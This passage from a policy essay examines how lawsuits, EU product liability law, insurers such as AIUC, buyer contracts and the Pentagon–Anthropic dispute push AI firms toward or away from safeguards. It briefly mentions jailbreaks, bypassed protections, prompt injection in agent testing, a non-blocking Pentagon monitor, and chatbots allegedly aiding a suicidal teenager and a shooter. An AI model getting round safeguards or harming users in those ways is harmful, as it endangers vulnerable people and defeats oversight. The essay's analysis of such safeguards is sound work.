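A narrower request may have a better chance. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it added safeguards. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. The pause is the strongest sign so far that a lawsuit can change a frontier developer's conduct before any ruling, though OpenAI was also facing federal investigators and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

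Companies that slow AI development together face another legal risk. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to do so.

### What defendants argue

A plaintiff must show that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult in suicide cases because suicide usually has several causes. Courts once tended to treat suicide as the victim's own act rather than the result of a defendant's carelessness, though they have made exceptions where it was foreseeable. The plaintiff must also show that the missing safeguard would have made a difference. Detailed chat logs help because they record what the user and the chatbot said, but they cannot show what a teenager would have done after seeing a helpline number.

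**Misuse.** OpenAI answered the Raines by saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed its protections, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A company generally remains responsible for misuse that it could foresee, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use. The referrals are a better defence, at least against the claim that safeguards were absent. The family can reply that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation when repeated referrals didn't work.

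Misuse is a stronger defence when the user harms someone else. Plaintiffs in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also denies liability for the criminal use of factual information and argues that ChatGPT is not a product. A decision on OpenAI's motions would show whether other federal judges in Florida accept the reasoning in Garcia's case.

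Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from escaping liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

**Free speech.** According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Character Technologies argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led to suicide, and that its users have a right to receive what its chatbots produce. In one such case, in 1988, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a teenager who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. But unlike a record, which plays the same words to everyone, a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who may have just said that he wants to die.

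The judge in Garcia's case said only that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and Goldman considers it plainly wrong to suggest that strings of words might not be speech. They are probably right on that point, but that doesn't mean the companies should win, because a court could accept that the output is speech and still require a safeguard that does not depend on its message. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which weakens his argument at least for sexual material.

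**Section 230** of a 1996 US law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network from most suits over its users' posts. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its provider looks more like the author than the host, and Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked for dismissal. The defence could still matter where someone else supplied the content, as when a user writes a character's personality or a chatbot quotes a website word for word. A platform that only hosts AI images made elsewhere has a much better claim to protection.

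### Europe's new product liability law

American judges still disagree about whether software is a product, but the EU is settling the question by legislation. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

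Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the needs of the group the product is for, which would matter for a chatbot aimed at teenagers. The claimant does not have to prove fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a company breaks a law on safeguards, a private claim against it could therefore be much easier to win.

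Providers can also be liable after the sale if they fail to supply a safety update that was within their control, and a substantial update can bring an older system under the new rules. But a product is not defective merely because a better one is available, so a product that lacks a competitor's safeguard is not automatically defective in Europe either.

The directive has two large gaps. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost data, but not for an invasion of privacy alone. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude would need to show something like a diagnosed condition. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A provider can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although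 countries may limit that defence. The defence would now be difficult to use in cases involving jailbreaks or harm to suicidal users.

### Requirements or only settlements?

American litigation has not yet produced a clear requirement for any particular safeguard. The most important ruling on chatbots came at an early stage of a case that then settled. Trial court decisions also do not bind other courts. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) let plaintiffs plead that the Uber app was a product, but noted that a written trial court ruling in California "has no precedential value".

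In one case that did reach a judgment, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after the radio host Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT's false statements about him (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). Among other problems, Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Defamation law has its own rules, but the case shows that a plaintiff who cannot name the missing safeguard can lose.

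Settlements are likely to remain common because companies want to avoid a jury that sympathizes with the plaintiff and a binding precedent. TikTok and Snap settled a similar dispute over social media addiction shortly before trial, without disclosing the terms (Mazumdaru, 2026, *TikTok settles amid looming social media addiction trial*). Even a verdict may not be very informative, because a jury can find that ChatGPT was defective without saying what would have made it safe, and the next jury can disagree.

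Companies have nevertheless changed their products under this pressure. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending. Regulators and legislators were also pressing them, so the changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone. But each new safeguard gives later plaintiffs a better example of a reasonable alternative design, which makes a company that still lacks it easier to sue. Litigation can therefore raise the general level of protection without specifying what that level should be.

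Lawsuits put the most pressure on companies with money and a reputation to lose, and usually only after someone has been hurt. Uthmeier, who is already suing OpenAI, seems unwilling to rely on the courts alone. He is also seeking a Florida law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

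## Insurers: excluding AI risk, or covering it on conditions

An insurer risks its own money when it covers a company against lawsuits over the company's AI. It can refuse to cover harm involving AI, or cover it only if the company adopts certain safeguards. Large American insurers have mostly prepared to refuse, while a few specialist insurers have begun to offer cover with conditions.

### The three endorsements of January 2026

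Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when outsiders claim that the business injured them or damaged their property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that many insurers use. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional endorsements, which are clauses that change a policy. Insurance Journal published Verisk's description of them.

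| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods sold or work finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

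Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Either of the first two endorsements might therefore exclude a claim over a fake nude. A claim over a chatbot user's suicide would probably count as bodily injury, which CG 40 48 does not exclude.

The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. The phrase "arising out of" broadens the exclusions even more than this definition does. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer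 could refuse to pay, however small a part AI played. Lathrop GPM adds that it makes no difference whether the business built the AI tool or bought it.

Some insurers have written even broader clauses. W.R. Berkley designed an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved.

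No leading court case has yet tested how far these exclusions reach. Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, expects arguments over causes, because AI is becoming part of ordinary work and it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from whatever went wrong. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, made a similar complaint about broad exclusions and said there had been very few claims so far, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. (Brokers earn their living by arranging cover, so they have a reason to dislike exclusions.)

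### How many insurers use them

Insurers usually file new policy wording with state regulators before using it, and these filings are the best evidence of adoption. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none a year earlier, and that 2,369 of them were in force.

These figures count filing records, not insurers or policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records, and a form in force only allows the insurer to add the exclusion. AIG, for example, has obtained the option to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to use it. The headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) therefore overstates its evidence, which is the same count of records.

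CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, states that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. It also cites a news report that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but in September *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI.

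More insurers are excluding AI risk, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many businesses have lost cover. The trend is partly American, and some British insurers have begun stating expressly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### Why a blanket exclusion rewards no safeguard

Suppose two shops each run a customer-service chatbot. One has tested its chatbot for dangerous advice and filters the answers, and the other has done neither. If both policies contain the CG 40 47 exclusion, neither insurer will pay when a chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. The first shop gets no lower premium or extra cover for its safeguards. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal".

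An exclusion can still make a company more careful, because the company has to pay for any harm itself. But this works only if the company knows about the exclusion and has enough money to pay, and many small businesses may have neither the knowledge nor the money. Some companies will respond by not using AI at all, which avoids the harm without improving any safeguard.

The exclusions also put pressure on companies that control few of the safeguards. A shop can filter its chatbot's answers but cannot retrain the underlying model. It also can't easily recover uninsured losses from the model's provider. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other providers have similar terms, although several protect customers against copyright claims.

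Insurers have reason to be cautious. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability and found that it failed three. Insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. Insurance also depends on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few. If thousands of businesses run the same model, one defect could harm them all at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the same problem inside one factory, where a badly adjusted AI inspection system could pass an entire run of defective goods before anyone noticed.

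### AIUC-1: tests first, then cover

The best-developed attempt at conditional cover comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. It publishes a standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents, systems that take actions such as answering calls or issuing refunds. An agent that meets the standard can qualify for insurance. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps" to become certified.

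The standard has six domains, which Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describe roughly as follows:

- **Data and privacy:** limits on what information the agent can reach and reveal
- **Security:** protection against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in the text an agent reads
- **Safety:** outside testing for harmful outputs, monitoring, and human review of what the monitoring flags
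- **Reliability:** tests for invented facts and unauthorised actions
- **Accountability:** named people in charge, approval processes and plans for failures
- **Society:** guardrails against use of the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse

A company first chooses which agent to certify and fixes any obvious gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent with more than 5,000 test scenarios modelled on real failures. An accredited auditor, such as Schellman or BSI, examines evidence that the required controls exist, and AIUC issues the certificate. A company that already has good AI governance may finish in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The certificate lasts a year, but AIUC retests the agent every quarter and updates the scenarios. Mindgard notes that AIUC has not published what happens if an agent fails a retest.

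ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced in February that it was the first company with a policy based on the certificate. The policy covers its voice agents, for instance when one gives a customer false information. ElevenLabs says the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. The announcement does not give the number of failed tests or the premium, or name any safeguard that ElevenLabs added to get the policy. It is therefore hard to tell whether the prospect of insurance made the agents safer or the policy went to a company that was already careful.

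ElevenLabs also says in the announcement that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification because they inherit its safeguards, and that one customer certified its agent in four weeks. If insurers ask many small deployers for the same certificate, it may be cheapest for the platform to build in the safeguards once for everyone.

AIUC-1 is stricter about some harms than others. According to CompliancePoint's summary, the society domain calls for companies to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, which suggests that documentation alone could be enough. For much the same reason, Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to check what testing supports the safety and society controls. The standard seems strictest about failures that would hurt the business using the agent, which are probably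 what most of its customers want to insure against.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that the company seeking a certificate picks its own auditor and decides what counts as the "agent", so it could leave its riskiest tools out of the test.

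AIUC's founders reply that insurance resolves this conflict, because AIUC also loses if it certifies a dangerous agent that then causes losses. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast page for an interview with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, sums up the argument as "the tester has skin in the game". An ordinary auditor usually keeps its fee whatever happens to the client's customers.

The reply is a good one in principle, but AIUC has less at stake than it implies. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs and prices the policies but is not a licensed insurer. A partner such as Beazley pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on losses being low. A bad certificate could therefore cost AIUC future income, but most of the immediate loss would fall on the partner. The argument also applies only to agents that are insured as well as certified. If a company buys the certificate to impress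 customers and never takes out a policy, AIUC earns a fee and bears no insurance loss.

Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor with no conflict of interest. Its independence helps when it checks documents and procedures, but AIUC runs the attacks on the agent, which are the most relevant test of whether a safeguard works. A separate laboratory could run them instead, and the insurer could still use the results.

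### What other insurers ask for

Other insurers have chosen quite different conditions. The details below come mainly from CSIS, with those on Testudo from Big "I".

| Seller | What it covers | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than promised | Insurer and client agree on a target accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented facts, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per client |
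| Testudo | Claims over false outputs, defamation, injury and leaked data | No cover for AI developers or companies that modify models; no "invasive" audits |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | AIUC-1 certificate; up to $50 million per client |

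Beazley's underwriters, the staff who decide whether to accept a risk and set the price, also ask structured questions about how a client governs its AI. CFC, another specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026.

Munich Re's approach is the easiest to connect to a particular safeguard. The company has evaluated and insured an AI tool for screening mortgages, and it pays if a system misses the agreed target. An insurer could in principle agree on a target for how often users get past a filter, and charge less for a better filter. Testudo promises light checks, which makes its policy easier to buy, but without close inspection Testudo will have trouble telling a well-protected chatbot from a badly protected one.

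These products are small compared with the claims that large developers face. OpenAI had reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. An insurer's threat to withhold cover puts pressure on a start-up that needs it to win customers, but much less on a developer that already has to carry most of its own risk.

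### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else bears the loss, an effect called moral hazard. In a December 2025 article, Trout set out a model of when the benefits of insurance outweigh this effect. He works for AIUC, which did not fund the article, and he co-wrote a case for insurance with its founders, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist).

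His model begins with the care a company would take without insurance. Cover reduces that care by an amount m, because the insurer will pay, and the insurer's own efforts increase it by an amount r. Insurance makes the company more careful only if r > m.

An insurer has several ways to raise r. It can leave the client to pay the first part of any loss, base each premium on the client's actual risk, monitor the client, insist on a safety code, or refuse to pay if the client broke the policy's terms. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Higher policy limits tend to increase m, so an insurer that offers more cover has to check more carefully.

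Extra care is worth having only if the company was taking too little. Competition, overconfidence or the hope of a government bailout can lead a company to take too little care. The classic cause is being judgment-proof, the legal term for being too poor to pay for the harm one does.

Suppose a developer has $20 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the company can lose only the $20 million it has, so its own expected loss is $200,000. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $2.5 million in expected damage each year but save the company only $100,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

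Now suppose the law makes the company insure the full $500 million, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected damage. The safeguard cuts that premium from $5 million to $2.5 million, so it more than pays for itself. The company would not buy this policy by choice, because it would spend $5 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $200,000. If the insurer based the premium on the company's revenue instead of its risk, the safeguard would save nothing and the company would again leave it out.

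The example also assumes that a court would make someone pay for the damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, argues that insurance probably will not work without liability. If developers owed nothing for the harm they caused, they would have little to insure.

### What happened in cyber insurance

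Insurers did something similar with hacking. When they found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses nobody had priced, they excluded those losses and then sold separate cyber policies. Supporters of this market credit it with making companies safer. Tech Policy Press, for example, links insurers' worries in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

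Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more critical of insurers. They agree that many insurers require multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls, but say insurers usually check with long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses encryption without revealing that the encryption is badly set up. Because the answers reveal so little about risk, insurers mostly set premiums by a client's revenue or industry. Companies that invest in better security often get no discount, like the developer in the example above.

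Better checks exist, but insurers feared losing customers to rivals that asked fewer questions. They also learned less from their own claims because the lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff used the record in court.

The weakness became expensive for insurers in 2019 and 2020, when claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose sharply and unexpectedly. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many clients. By covering ransom payments, they had arguably helped to finance the criminals, according to CSIS's summary of Schwarcz and Wolff's research.

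These accounts are compatible. Insurers can probably spread a precaution that is cheap, well understood and easy to confirm, such as multi-factor authentication, but they have been much worse at finding out which precautions work. Few safeguards for generative AI are as easy to confirm as multi-factor authentication. An insurer can learn from a questionnaire that a chatbot has a classifier for self-harm, but not whether the classifier detects a suicidal teenager who never uses the word "suicide".

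Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble with AI, since there is less agreement about good practice and many incidents never become public. They fear that insurers will settle for symbolic safeguards that help clients in court without protecting anyone. A 2022 article by Abraham and Schwarcz, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, takes a similar view of insurance in general. According to Trout, such critics describe insurers underpricing risk to win market share, failing to coordinate, and encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information.

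AIUC-1 partly answers this criticism because it tests how an agent behaves and repeats the tests every quarter. This is a real improvement on a questionnaire, but the commercial pressure remains, and a rival that promises no invasive audits is already in the market. Schwarcz and Wolff propose that governments collect incident data instead of waiting for insurers to do it. California's SB 53 is a start, although insurers may not learn much from its confidential reports.

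### Should the law require insurance?

Trout expects insurance to do the most good against catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. Companies already have reasons to prevent ordinary product failures, because customers can leave and lawsuits are affordable. But a rare disaster could bankrupt the developer many times over, and founders tend to assume it will not happen to them.

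He also thinks a single insurer could fix underinvestment in safety research, which arises because each developer pays the full cost of its own research while its rivals share the benefit. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire protection for houses. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so each owner spends too little on it, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all the fires prevented.

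This is why Trout favours a narrow mandate. It would require a few leading developers to insure only against catastrophic harm, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have reason to insist that the others take care. With only one insurer, developers could not shop around for the most lenient. Trout would also forbid developers from relying solely on a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its own parent, because no outsider would then have money at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives.

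The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* supports mandatory insurance as an alternative to private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations. The article objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that judge them, whereas an insurer would risk its own capital. The objection is fair, but the record of cyber insurance suggests that risking capital is not enough when insurers compete for the same clients. Trout's single insurer would address that problem better than a general requirement to buy cover from any insurer.

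However, these are the risks insurers know least about. They have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and they may not have enough money to pay claims. SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage is more than three times the cover OpenAI reportedly had. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising some of the capital from investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

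The usual model for compulsory AI insurance is nuclear power, and Yoshua Bengio has called for a mandate based on it. Since 1957, a US law has combined private insurance for reactors with a federal backstop. CSIS objects that the United States has about a hundred reactors in known places, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This is a strong objection to insuring every user of AI under such a scheme, but a weaker one to Trout's proposal, which would cover only a handful of developers.

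An insurance mandate limited to catastrophes would leave other rules to deal with fake nudes and harm to suicidal users. Trout excludes routine harms on the grounds that customers and lawsuits already restrain the companies responsible. That is plausible for a well-known chatbot whose subscription parents can cancel. It is not plausible for an undressing app, but an operator that ignores a ban is unlikely to buy compulsory insurance either.

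## Customers: safeguards as a condition of purchase

A business that buys an AI product can refuse to sign until the seller adds the safeguards it wants, without waiting for a new law or for someone to get hurt. But a powerful customer can also press a seller to drop restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### How one contract reaches other companies

Suppose a bank wants a customer-service assistant from a small software company, which builds it on another company's model. The bank first sends the software company a questionnaire about how the assistant filters its answers and who handles complaints. Since the software company could exaggerate, the bank also asks for a certificate from an outside auditor. The contract then lets the bank inspect the software company's records and requires the company to cover the bank's losses if the assistant causes harm, a promise known as an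 indemnity.

The software company does not control the model, so it asks the model's provider for similar promises. Lawyers call this "flowing down" the terms. If enough banks want the same certificate, companies without it stop winning contracts, and sellers find it cheaper to meet the standard for every customer.

The indemnity is often the weak point. Suppose a jailbreak makes the assistant send customers to a fraudulent website, and the bank loses $3 million, which the software company has promised to cover in full. If the provider's terms limit its liability to the last twelve months' fees, as OpenAI's standard business terms do, and those fees were $150,000, the software company must pay the other $2.85 million. The software company then has a strong reason to buy a better filter, but the provider has much less reason to improve the model itself.

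### ISO/IEC 42001 and Microsoft's suppliers

The easiest certificate for buyers to ask for is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It certifies a company's management system, so an auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks and effects on others, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard does not set a maximum bypass rate, and the auditor does not have to attack the model. Two certified companies could therefore offer image generators that produce forbidden pictures at very different rates, such as once in 1,000 attempts and once in three. The certificate still has some value, because an auditor should object if a company finds a serious weakness and then ignores its own procedure for fixing it.

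Microsoft began to add AI to its supplier requirements in 2024, less than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, according to Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024). Under Microsoft's current *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), any supplier that provides an AI system must declare every year that it complies with Microsoft's requirements, including a section on AI. It must also get independent confirmation that it meets the AI section, through either an assessor or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

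Microsoft enforces this through its purchasing software. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for its declaration gets a "red" status, and Microsoft's staff cannot place new orders covered by the programme until the status turns green. An assessor's letter may not contain exceptions, so the supplier has to fix every failure first. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as other private audits. Suppliers must also name subcontractors that handle personal or confidential data.

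These rules apply to companies that develop AI and to those that only install or run it, so even a small consultancy that sets up someone else's chatbot for Microsoft needs the outside check. Microsoft also uses the standard as a seller. It has matched every control in the standard's main annex to its own practices for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and shares the result with customers. A standard that a company can use both when buying and when selling is likely to spread, whether or not it measures what people most want to know.

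### What the US government asks sellers

The US government is a very large buyer, and since December 2025 it has had a standard set of requests for sellers of language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-26-04, sets out these requests. It implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral.

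Agencies must ask every seller for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which states what users may and may not do with the model
- a summary document on the model, system or data, such as a system card
- guides that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency can ask for more if it needs to. The optional items include the kinds of output that safety filters restrict, the results of bias tests, and any controls a reseller has added. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) put the memorandum into its purchasing guidance in May.

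Some of this concerns safety, but only indirectly. A system card usually describes a model's risks and the measures against them, and an agency may use it to compare offers if it announces in advance that it will. But the memorandum does not require any safeguard against weapons, self-harm or sexual imagery, and the attack testing it mentions is for finding bias. An agency that asks about safety filters may also be looking for filters that restrict too much. Agencies can ask sellers to disclose changes made to comply with foreign rules, which might include safeguards added for the EU's ban.

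A separate memorandum from April 2025 requires agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people. The agencies are responsible for this testing, although they will probably ask sellers for help. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not apply to national security systems, where the government's demands have gone in the opposite direction.

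### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the Pentagon, even permitting offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

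These limits were organisational safeguards that existed only in the contract and depended on the Pentagon complying with it. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits by technical means. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

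On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier for security reasons. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

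Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Pentagon officials then told staff to write the ban on Anthropic's products into all current and future contracts with defence companies. This was another flow-down term, but it excluded a company for insisting on limits.

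### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and the designation under an older procurement law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to pause the designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
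| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Set aside the designation under the older law as unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that a Pentagon official had written, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also accepted evidence that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

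The judges in Washington looked at a differently worded law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its functions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, because the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

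Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar objection on behalf of technology companies, which have an interest in controlling their own licences.

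Henderson's warning is persuasive. A buyer that needs a product for autonomous weapons can reasonably reject one whose terms forbid that use, but it does not need to call the seller a security threat, and that label can frighten away other customers. Still, the majority's point about new versions has merit, because a military that depends on a model has reason to worry about who will train its replacement.

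Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

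The dispute shows that a seller's limits on use are vulnerable when the customer is large and rivals will accept the customer's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A seller with an unusually good product still keeps some bargaining power, and by April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, so it does not mean that governments will object to filters for child abuse images.

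### Do buyers pay for safeguards?

Nobody seems to have published a good measure of how much more buyers will pay for a model with better safeguards. The Pentagon dispute produced some sales evidence, but the customers involved were worried about the government's reaction, so we can infer little about what they thought of the limits themselves. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to evidence the company gave the California court. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

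Consumers seemed to react the other way. Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US store the day after Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the Pentagon, and the market-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day. But switching between free apps costs nothing, and the limits in question would never have blocked a consumer's own request. When Anthropic covertly restricted what Claude Fable 5 would do for its users, they complained until the company backed down.

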